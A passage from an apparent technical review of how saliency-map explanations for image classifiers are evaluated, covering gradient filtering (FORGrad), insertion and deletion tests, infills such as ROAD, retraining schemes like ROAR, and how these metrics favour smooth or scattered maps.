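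Tests that leave the image intact can help decide between these explanations. If smoothing removes noise, it should improve a map's results on these tests too. If it only makes the removal pattern gentler, it should leave the results unchanged, or even worsen them by spreading the map beyond the object's outline. Shuffled maps provide another check, because smoothing also makes their removal pattern gentler but can't give them relevant content.

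### A low-pass filter for the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues make the most detailed case for smoothing. They compared the spectra of gradient-based maps with those of query-based maps, which methods such as RISE and occlusion produce by altering the image and observing only the classifier's outputs. Averaged over 1,000 photographs, the gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies than the query-based maps, with Grad-CAM in between. The gradient-based maps also tended to score lower on the removal test, which the researchers calculated as the insertion score minus the deletion score.

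The fine detail comes from the gradient, and largely from the network's down-sampling steps. Their remedy, FORGrad, therefore filters the gradient before the saliency method uses it:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the image and take its Fourier transform.
2. Remove the frequencies above a cut-off σ and transform the result back.
3. Run the saliency method with the filtered gradient in place of the original.

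Each combination of network and method gets its own cut-off,

σ* = argmax_σ E[F(φ_σ(x))],

where φ_σ(x) is the map made with cut-off σ, F is insertion minus deletion, and the average runs over 1,280 ImageNet validation photographs. A cut-off of 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. For gradient × input on ResNet-50, the best value was 10, which keeps fewer than 1% of the gradient's Fourier components.

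The table shows the scores on another 1,280 photographs, before and after filtering. VarGrad, the only method that is new here, takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
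| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

Filtering raised the score in 15 of the 21 cases and lowered it in three. On ResNet-50, filtered SmoothGrad scored higher than Grad-CAM (0.31) and close to RISE (0.41), using about a thirteenth of RISE's computing time. The 0.04 fall for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt is odd because it is large for sets of photographs this size. The tuning could have chosen no filter, so a loss can only come from differences between the two sets.

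### Tuning the filter on the score that judges it

Using new photographs for the final test guards against a cut-off that suits only the tuning photographs, but not against a bias in the score itself. If insertion minus deletion is higher for compact removal patterns, tuning will select the amount of blur that raises the score most through this bias, and that blur will raise it just as much on the new photographs.

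In a repeat of the ResNet-50 experiment with random noise as the infill, the insertion half of the plain gradient's score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while the deletion half worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Across all seven methods, insertion improved for six and stayed level for one, while deletion worsened for five, stayed level for one and improved for one. Gentler removal patterns alone would also improve insertion and worsen deletion, and would affect insertion more.

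An improvement in both insertion and deletion scores is harder to attribute to texture. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025), replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad raised ResNet-50's insertion score from 0.257 to 0.395 and lowered its deletion score from 0.125 to 0.117. On VGG-16, insertion rose from 0.210 to 0.339 and deletion barely changed (0.076 to 0.075). The deletion improvements are small, but an effect of texture alone should have made the deletion scores worse.

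Muzellec and colleagues also used μFidelity, which replaces random sets of pixels and tests whether the output falls most for the sets with the highest total score in the map. The map doesn't determine which pixels are replaced, so smoothing it can't make the removal pattern gentler. If FORGrad improved the ranking, μFidelity should have risen, yet on ResNet-50 it changed by no more than 0.02 for any method. Muzellec and colleagues say that μFidelity favours fine-grained maps, which could hide a real gain. But if FORGrad were only removing a band of pure noise from the gradient, the best cut-off should be the same for both tests, and they found that the cut-off with the best removal score was often not the best for μFidelity.

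To check for such biases, they scored two kinds of random map on 1,000 examples each. One kind had a single soft blob at a random position, and the other had the same values scattered over the image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same values, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |
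| Input gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |

They conclude that insertion minus deletion has no apparent bias, but the scattered maps scored 0.059 higher than the blobs. This advantage came entirely from deletion, where the scattered maps nearly matched the real gradient. On insertion they did slightly worse than the blobs. The result is still useful evidence for FORGrad, because the blobs should have scored higher if compactness alone raised the combined score.

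But a single blob is a poor substitute for a filtered gradient. A filtered gradient ranks the whole image, whereas a blob map is empty or nearly so outside the blob, so most of its removal order depends on ties or negligible differences. Filtered maps from other photographs would be a closer match, but Muzellec and colleagues report no such control, though it would be easy to run. Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score on ResNet-50 by 0.14. If it raised the score of SmoothGrad maps shuffled between photographs by the same amount, the whole gain would come from texture.

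Another comparison is evidence against a purely textural explanation. Muzellec and colleagues tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. For gradient × input, this scored 0.22, against 0.26 for filtering the gradient and 0.20 for no filter. Multiplying a filtered gradient by the pixel values puts some of the photograph's fine detail back into the map, so the higher-scoring map was probably the rougher one. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of filtering order. For SmoothGrad, averaging and filtering should give the same result in either order, yet the scores were 0.32 and 0.37, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way, such as the cut-off or when absolute values were taken.

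### Predicting small changes in the output

The best evidence for FORGrad that doesn't depend on insertion or deletion is that the filtered gradient still predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input, which is a gradient's basic function. Muzellec and colleagues compared the true output f(x + ε) with the prediction f(x) + ε·∇_σf(x), where ∇_σf is the filtered gradient. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient even at a cut-off of 5. On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling its values gave errors about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient. Randomly placed smooth blobs also did much worse, so smoothness alone doesn't make a good predictor.

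Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise. Whether the test supports this depends on how it changes the pixels. Suppose the gradient at four pixels is (3, 1, 3, 1) and a strong filter smooths it to (2, 2, 2, 2). If every pixel brightens by 0.1, both versions predict a rise of 0.8. If the pixels change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the full gradient predicts a rise of 0.4 and the filtered one predicts no change. The paper describes the changes only as different values of ε and doesn't say how they vary across the image. If they were mostly smooth, the high frequencies would have had little effect on the predicted change, even if they were informative.

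The gradient's high frequencies clearly do matter for predicting how a network responds to fine patterns. Yin and colleagues' experiments with single waves showed that normally trained ImageNet networks react strongly to waves with frequencies well above a cut-off of 10, whereas a gradient filtered at 10 would predict no reaction. So some of what FORGrad removes is an accurate record of the network's sensitivity to fine patterns, not noise. This helps to explain why SmoothGrad and the input gradient did well in Nieradzik and colleagues' one-level test. But someone who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the dog or the lawn could reasonably filter it out.

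### Questions about coloured shapes

Tests with known answers avoid altered images altogether. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras and colleagues, consists of 10,000 computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured solids on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" In the simple version, each of the 39,761 questions concerns one object. A network that answers correctly should have used that object, and the plain background offers no useful context. The test has two measures:

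- Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies on the target object.
- Rank accuracy takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the object's size in pixels, and gives the share of them that lie on the object.

The table gives mean mass accuracy for correctly answered questions.

| Method | All simple questions | Large target objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
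| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Fine-grained maps can evidently be accurate. Grad-CAM, the smoothest method in the comparison, was one of the two worst. Arras and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM averaging the gradient over all positions, which dilutes information about where the evidence is.

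SmoothGrad's lead over the plain gradient looks like support for noise removal, but it depends on the settings. It needed 300 noisy copies per image and very weak noise. With the settings its inventors recommend, Arras and colleagues report that mass accuracy would have dropped by at least 0.10, which wipes out nearly the whole gain. On large objects, SmoothGrad did slightly worse than the plain gradient even with the best settings. (Every method had the benefit of tuning on the correct answers. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey reference image but only 0.27 with a black one.)

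Mass accuracy doesn't favour blobs. A map with ten bright dots on the sphere gets a perfect score, and blurring those dots can only spread some of their attribution off the sphere. Rank accuracy does slightly favour solid shapes, because if a map marks only the sphere's outline, the rest of its K pixels must come from elsewhere. The main limitation is that the network is small and the scenes are simple, so the gradients may be less noisy than those of ResNet-50 on photographs.

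### Four photographs in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested smoothing directly. They arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and made a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in that class's cell, so a map that spreads its values evenly gets 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and they did not remove or cover any part of them.

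Gradient-based maps computed at the input put positive values outside the correct cell nearly as often as inside it. Rao and colleagues then blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input with a Gaussian filter. On VGG-11, the scores rose steadily with the width of the filter. With the widest filter, 257 pixels across, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The test removes no pixels, so a gentler removal pattern can't explain the gain.

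The gain comes from positive and negative values cancelling out. Suppose the gradient × input values for the class "dog" are 5, −4, 3 and −2 in the dog's cell and 4, −5, 2 and −3 in a neighbouring cell. The positive values add up to 8 and 6, so the dog's cell gets 57% of the positive total. Averaging within each cell replaces every value with 0.5 in the dog's cell and −0.5 in the other, so the dog's cell now gets 100%. Gradient × input values add up to the class score if the network has no bias terms, so a local sum can be meaningful even where the individual values look like noise. Blurring after taking absolute values would give an average of 3.5 in both cells, which would not distinguish the dog's cell from its neighbour.

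This benefit depends on the network. On ResNet-18, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the values inside the network around zero and so makes the signs of the contributions nearly arbitrary. When they added it to VGG-11, blurring no longer helped gradient × input there either.

The grid test favours blobs. Each cell is 224 pixels wide, so a map that highlights the correct quarter of the picture gets a full score even if it highlights the lawn and misses the dog. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't judge detail within a cell. Their result therefore supports blurred maps only as a guide to which cell contains the evidence.

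Their second test, DiFull, has the opposite tendency. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification step, so the other three cells can't affect a photograph's score. Any value a map assigns to them is certainly wrong. Gradient-based maps were almost perfect, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is zero, and blurring made them slightly worse by spreading values across the borders. Grad-CAM did badly. When the same class appeared in two opposite corners, it marked both, although only one could have influenced the score.

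Smoothing signed gradients can thus recover real information about where the evidence lies, at least on a coarse scale. FORGrad also filters signed values, so some of its gain is probably real, but how much is unknown without testing shuffled maps. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) found modest gains on insertion minus deletion in their own test of FORGrad in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. The score rose from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient and from 0.374 to 0.407 for Integrated Gradients, apparently averaged over four networks.

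### Maps optimised for insertion and deletion

Zhang and McMillan searched for the saliency map with the highest insertion score. This would be the most direct way to find a faithful map if a high removal score meant that a map was faithful. Their method, EQO, optimises five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to make the class score as high as possible for each mask. It then averages the masks to produce the saliency map.

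On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO scored 0.849 on insertion with ResNet-50, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. Yet its maps were fragmented and noisy, and it did worse on deletion than every other method (0.207, against 0.139 for Grad-CAM). Rough maps usually show the opposite pattern, doing well on deletion and badly on insertion. Insertion tends to favour smooth maps when patterns disturb the classifier by accident, but an optimiser can find rough patterns that push the classifier towards the desired class.

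Zhang and McMillan confirmed this by running the optimiser on an all-black image with a chosen target class. The convolutional networks then predicted that class in 92.8% to 100% of cases. Because the image contained no evidence for the class, the mask's pattern must have created it.

They then asked whether the network reached its answer in the usual way. For each photograph, they switched off channels near the end of the network, one by one, until the probability of the class had halved. They repeated the insertion test with the same channels off and computed

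ρ = (insertion score with the channels off) / (normal insertion score).

For EQO, ρ was 0.82 on ResNet-50, and for all the other methods compared, it was between 0.38 and 0.46. EQO's images therefore produced the right class mostly through channels that had played little part in the original decision. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged.

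To prevent rerouting, they changed the optimiser to skip any step that would move a unit's activity further from its value on the original photograph. The strictest version still scored 0.590 on insertion, with a ρ of 0.42, and produced the requested class from a black image in only 0.1% of cases. Its maps were also coherent without any blurring. This suggests that the fragments in EQO's maps were closely tied to unusual activity in the network, so fragmentation is a reasonable warning sign in an optimised map.

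Ordinary fine-grained maps show a milder form of the same problem. During insertion with Grad-CAM++ maps, the activity in ResNet-50's last block had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the activity on the original photograph, where 1 means the same direction. With Integrated Gradients it was 0.49, lower than EQO's 0.59. The perturbation artefact is therefore visible in the network's internal activity, which evidently moves far from its normal state when images reappear as speckle.

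However, a low ρ doesn't guarantee that a map explains the classifier's decision. Because ρ is a ratio, a smooth map made for a different photograph could also get a low ρ if its insertion score were low and mostly disappeared when the channels were off. On a vision transformer, a version of ρ that masks image patches gave similar values for EQO (0.453) and two established methods (0.467 and 0.462).

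Two other groups train a second network to produce high-scoring maps in a single step. One of them, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (*Learn to Rank*, 2026), expected that training on individual pixels would teach this network to exploit high-frequency weaknesses of the classifier. They therefore remove whole squares of 8 to 32 pixels during training, vary the grid at random, and penalise isolated peaks. The resulting maps still did well when tested pixel by pixel on a vision transformer, scoring 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, against 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. The maps also follow the outlines of objects closely, but some of that detail may come from the pretrained image network inside the explainer rather than from the classifier's responses. Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion proxies for explanation quality.

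Møller and colleagues train on individual pixels, with black, blurred and random infills. Their method, Ra-NEM, had the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score across four networks (0.494, against 0.422 for RISE). It came first on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Møller and colleagues suggest that a preference for spatially cohesive maps helps methods like RISE on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but may hold them back on networks that divide the image into patches. If so, the amount of smoothing that maximises a score depends on the network, and a filter tuned on ResNet-50 may be wrong for a transformer.

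### Training a network to give smoother maps

Developers can also make the classifier's gradients less noisy instead of smoothing the map. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with a small block near the start of the network. The block blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original values. A map from such a network can be both smooth and faithful, because its smoothness reflects how the classifier works.

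Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when noise was added to the image, and the blur made them more stable still. On another measure, which compares changes in the map with changes in the output, adversarial training made the maps less stable. The blur recovered only part of the lost stability in the main experiments, so the normally trained networks remained the most stable on this measure.

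Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training caused most of the loss, though the blur lowered accuracy by another four points on ImageNette.

Bhusal and colleagues also ran a removal test with an infill designed to look less artificial, in which higher scores are better. For the plain gradient on ImageNette, the score was 0.13 with either normal or adversarial training and rose to 0.19 with the added blur. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it fell from 0.32 with normal training to 0.28 with both adversarial training and blur. These scores are hard to compare because each belongs to a different classifier. Adversarial training changes which removal patterns disturb a network, so a score can change even if the maps are just as faithful as before.

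Finally, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the added blur. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. The students could not check what the networks had used, so their ratings measure only how convincing the maps looked. They placed the most trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate than the normally trained ones.

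## Changing the infill or the model to reduce the artefact

Subtracting the scores of shuffled maps estimates how much of a result comes from texture, but the gaps in the image still disturb the classifier. Several groups have tried to reduce this disturbance by filling the gaps with something less conspicuous or by using a classifier that is less sensitive to them.

These remedies mostly deal with the edges that removal creates, which disrupt the classifier more when the gaps are scattered. But scattered gaps also leave more usable information in the image than a solid gap of the same size, which helps the classifier. A remedy that deals only with the edges can therefore turn a test that favoured scattered maps into one that favours smooth maps.

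### What to put in the gaps

Møller et al. (2026) still use black for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion, as Petsiuk et al. (2018) did. Common infills differ in how visible they make the gap and in what they are based on.

| Infill | Source of the new values | Border of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A constant | Sharp, except in dark areas |
| Mean colour | A constant | Sharp, except where the image is close to that colour |
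| Blurred copy | The removed pixels and their surroundings | Faint |
| Noisy linear interpolation | The remaining pixels nearby | Faint |
| Generated content | The remaining pixels and a trained model | Faint if the model works well |

A blurred copy hides edges partly by keeping some of the image information that the test is supposed to remove. A dog's head, for example, becomes a brown smudge, but Yin and colleagues found that a network can classify many photographs from blobs of colour alone.

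Interpolation can turn the information in the remaining pixels into a form that the original classifier can use. Because it uses only those pixels, it can't restore information they lack.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues proposed such an infill in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, as part of a removal test called ROAD (remove and debias). They assume that each removed pixel is a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

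x = (1/6)·(sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12)·(sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write one such equation for every removed pixel, using the known values of any neighbours that are still in the image.
2. Solve all the equations together, since removed pixels that touch depend on each other.
3. Add a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact linear relationship.

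Suppose two adjacent pixels are missing, one on each side of a vertical edge where the brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. Before the noise is added, the equations give them values of 0.37 and 0.63, so the edge is restored but softer. An isolated gap in a flat area is restored exactly. A gap the size of the dog's head is filled with smoothly varying colour, and the head is lost.

Interpolation restores much more of the removed image content when the map is scattered than when it is smooth. Like the reconstructive infills that Blücher and colleagues tested, it can reverse which map texture each removal order favours.

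Rong and colleagues tested three infills on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of intact images correctly. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent, without retraining, when a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels.

| Infill | Most important 10% removed | Most important 50% removed | Least important 10% removed | Least important 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
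| Mean colour | 44.1 | 14.7 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| Noisy linear interpolation | 67.7 | 45.6 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| Generated content | 74.5 | 66.6 | 80.8 | 77.5 |

Replacing the least important half of the pixels with the mean colour caused a drop of 27 percentage points, while replacing them by interpolation caused a drop of less than 4. Most of the 27-point drop must have been an artefact, because the interpolated images contained no extra information about the removed pixels.

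When a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce plausible images, filled in the removed pixels, the classifier stayed surprisingly accurate even without the most important half of the pixels. In one example the generative network gave a dog new patterns on its body, and with 90% of the pixels missing it produced visible artefacts of its own. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) object that such models don't reliably produce images like the training data, and that replacing a feature with an invented one is not the same as removing it.

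The main argument for ROAD is that it makes the two removal orders agree. The next table shows the rank correlation between the orders for eight saliency methods, again without retraining. Food-101 contains larger photographs of dishes.

| Infill | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear interpolation | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Generated content | −0.07 | −0.44 |

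The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large, but on Food-101 interpolation made the agreement worse. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves lay very close together on Food-101, so small differences could change the ranking. The infill may have caused this closeness. Neighbouring pixels are usually more alike in larger photographs, so interpolation can restore scattered gaps almost completely, leaving little difference between the methods to measure. All eight methods were variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so the experiment doesn't show how ROAD treats a smooth map like Grad-CAM's.

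### When the outline reveals the class

The shape of the gap can also carry information. If a map marks the dog and the test paints the marked pixels grey, the image has a grey dog-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the removal masks, without any pixel values. For some maps its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M,

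I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the altered image. The test is meant to measure I(x′; C | M), the information about the class in the pixel values once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the information in the mask alone, and the last term is what the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class.

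Filling removed pixels with the mean colour leaves the mask plainly visible. A network with only three convolutional layers could tell removed pixels from original ones almost without error. Filling them by interpolation made this much harder.

The leak shows in the accuracy of retrained networks. With the most important half of the pixels removed, a network trained and tested on mean-colour images reached 75.0%, and one trained and tested on interpolated images reached 67.5%. Both kinds of image contain the same original pixels, so the outline probably accounts for much of the difference.

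Ordinary training gives a classifier no opportunity to learn which mask outlines go with which classes, but the outlines still affect its predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50. The model's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm with some patches missing as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles.

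### Removing tiles or superpixels

Another option is to average the map within tiles and remove whole tiles, as Samek and colleagues did with 9 × 9 blocks. This prevents single-pixel speckle and gives every removed piece the same shape.

The tiles can still form different patterns. Suppose the test removes half of a 224 × 224 image in tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. If the tiles form one solid half, the border between removed and intact pixels is 224 pixel-edges long. If they form a chessboard, it is 5,824, or 26 times as long. With single pixels, the chessboard's border would be 446 times as long as the solid half's, so tiles greatly reduce the texture effect but don't eliminate it. The test could instead remove one tile at a time and put it back before removing the next. Every map would then get the same hole, but the test would miss any evidence that appears twice in the image, because removing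 one copy leaves the other.

Tiles also discard detail. A map with 50,176 values becomes one with 196, and two maps that differ only within tiles get the same score. This matters little when testing whether the classifier relied on the dog or the lawn, but it is a problem when testing whether it relied on small features such as the whiskers.

Superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, lose less because their borders tend to follow outlines in the photograph. For the same reason, they may reveal more of the object's shape.

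However, the artefact still matters when large pieces are removed. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out patches quickly changed ResNet-50's decision, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the model's wrong predictions had little relation to the original class. They report similar conclusions for superpixels, other patch sizes and other infills.

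### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer can be tested without infill. The network turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Self-attention works with any number of tokens, so an evaluator can leave out the tokens of the removed patches. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and the removal adds no artificial edges to the input.

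Jain and colleagues compared removing patches from a transformer's input with blacking them out in ResNet-50. The transformer's decision stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing, and when it did change, the new class was usually related to the original one. Training the transformer on images with missing patches made little difference, which suggests that it was already robust to them.

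They then ran a most-important-first test with LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off and estimates the effect of each. Each network was tested with four sets of explanations:

- its own;
- those of a network of the same design, trained from a different random start;
- those of the other architecture;
- random ones.

On ResNet-50, all four sets of explanations changed the decision at about the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish real explanations from random ones. On the transformer, its own explanations changed the decision fastest, followed by its twin's. The ResNet's explanations and the random ones had little effect.

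This is the best result of any remedy, and it comes from the unaltered classifier. However, the method doesn't account for redundancy between neighbouring patches. Dropping every second patch leaves some of each part of the dog, while dropping a solid block may remove the whole dog, so a smooth map still has an advantage when the most important patches are dropped first. The method also can't compare details smaller than a patch, and it doesn't help when the classifier is a ResNet.

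### Retraining on the altered images

ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, makes altered images familiar by training new networks on them:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in every image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
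4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy suggests a better map. Hooker and colleagues applied this test to 18 ways of computing a map on three photo collections. They also tested the reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels, for a total of 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the class. They removed the variables in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 uninformative variables were gone.

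On photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to work without retraining, but did worse than a random ordering of pixels once the model was retrained. Only VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad clearly beat the random ordering.

The outline of the mask better explains why gradient maps scored worse than random pixels in ROAR. Unlike a random mask, a gradient mask carries information about the class, which the new network can learn to use. This information keeps accuracy high, which lowers the map's score in ROAR. Edges can't explain the result, because the new networks had adapted to them during retraining.

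Results after retraining also depend on the redundancy of neighbouring pixels. In the bird experiment by Song and colleagues, accuracy was higher when scattered pixels were removed than when a solid rectangle was removed, and the gap grew with the share removed. With a tenth of the image removed, accuracy was 75.6% for scattered pixels and 65.9% for the rectangle. With nine tenths removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither pattern depends on what a classifier uses, but the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR.

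Song and colleagues then smoothed existing maps with a narrow Gaussian filter, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Across the unsmoothed maps, the total variation of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing a detailed map on CIFAR-10 raised its ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM's.

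Smoothing can't add information about the classifier to a map, because the filter doesn't use the classifier. Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to show that a map can lose all such information and score better. The class is the value of the first pixel, and the map ranks first whichever pixel the classifier used, which is equally often the first or the second. After the top-ranked pixel is removed, a retrained network can reach at most 75% accuracy. If the map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel on top, the best possible accuracy falls to 50%, so the score improves even though the new map contains no information about the classifier.

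Together, the 81 comparisons and the rectangles are strong evidence that ROAR favours smooth maps in most-important-first removal, where the ordinary test favours scattered ones. The comparisons alone don't prove that ROAR is biased, because smoothing can also improve a ranking by removing noise.

The more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network. Suppose the original classifier relied on the lawn, and a faithful map highlights it. Once the lawn is removed, the new network learns to recognise the dog, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is reasonable for redundant evidence in general, but it is little help to an auditor who suspects a classifier of using the wrong evidence.

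### Training the classifier to tolerate gaps

Brocki and Chung also train on altered images, but they do it once, before computing any saliency maps. Their method selects half of the training batches and alters them as follows:

1. Draw a share of pixels at random, up to 30% for ImageNet and Food-101.
2. Set that share of the pixels to zero, at random positions.
3. At about one in a hundred of those positions, also blank out a square of up to 10 × 10 pixels.

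Because the gaps are random, their shapes are unrelated to the class, so learning them does not help the network classify images. The same network is then used for every map in the comparison. Accuracy fell modestly, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101, and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

The next table shows the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves on Food-101. A larger area is better. Signed maps rank pixels that count against the class below irrelevant ones.

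| Map | Normal training | Training with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

With normal training, squared SmoothGrad narrowly came first and signed gradient × input came last. When the network was trained on images with gaps, all three signed maps came far ahead of the others. Removing pixels that count against the class should raise the class score, and it did in the network trained with gaps. In the normally trained network, the score fell from the start, probably because the artefact outweighed the gain from removing those pixels.

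The scores of the absolute maps also moved closer together. Plain gradients gained 9.3 and squared SmoothGrad only 0.1, so part of squared SmoothGrad's earlier lead may have come from a removal pattern that disturbed the classifier less. But the new network has different gradients and therefore produces different maps, so the maps themselves may have improved.

Brocki and Chung compared their method with an older one that blanks out random solid rectangles during training. The older method didn't help, and the class score still fell immediately. Tolerance evidently depends on the patterns a network was trained on. A network trained mostly on small gaps may tolerate speckle but not the large holes that a Grad-CAM map produces. The comparison doesn't include such a map. With these settings, a training image also loses at most about 40% of its pixels on average, so a test that removes 80% again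 gives the network images unlike those it was trained on.

Here too, the classifier under test is not the original, which is a serious problem for an auditor examining a finished product. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the gap-tolerant network, although doing so lowers accuracy by a point or two.

### Weighting images by how natural they look

Qiu and colleagues leave both the classifier and the infill alone and adjust the output instead. A separate network, trained on the original data, estimates how natural each altered image is. It compares the image's internal features with the typical direction for each class and takes the highest similarity, h. The inlier score is then

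s = (h − h_grey)/(h_original − h_grey),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The intact photograph gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. If h is 0.8 for the photograph, 0.2 for the grey image and 0.35 for an altered one, then s = 0.25. The method multiplies the classifier's probability by s, so a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.15.

Qiu and colleagues mainly use this to improve methods such as RISE, which build maps from altered images, and they report better maps. They are concerned that classifiers can be too confident about strange images. They also propose a correction for removal tests, but the artefact in these tests usually makes the probability too low, and multiplying by s can only lower it further.

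Suppose a smooth map and a scattered map both lower the probability to 0.5, with inlier scores s of 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying the probability by s gives 0.40 and 0.15. In a deletion test, the scattered map would look much better because its images are less natural. It is safer in such a test to report s beside the curve, so readers can see where the images stop resembling photographs.

### Settings that decide the winner

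Researchers can choose from so many infills, removal units and training schemes that they can find settings that favour a particular method. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard protocol and no agreement on metrics.

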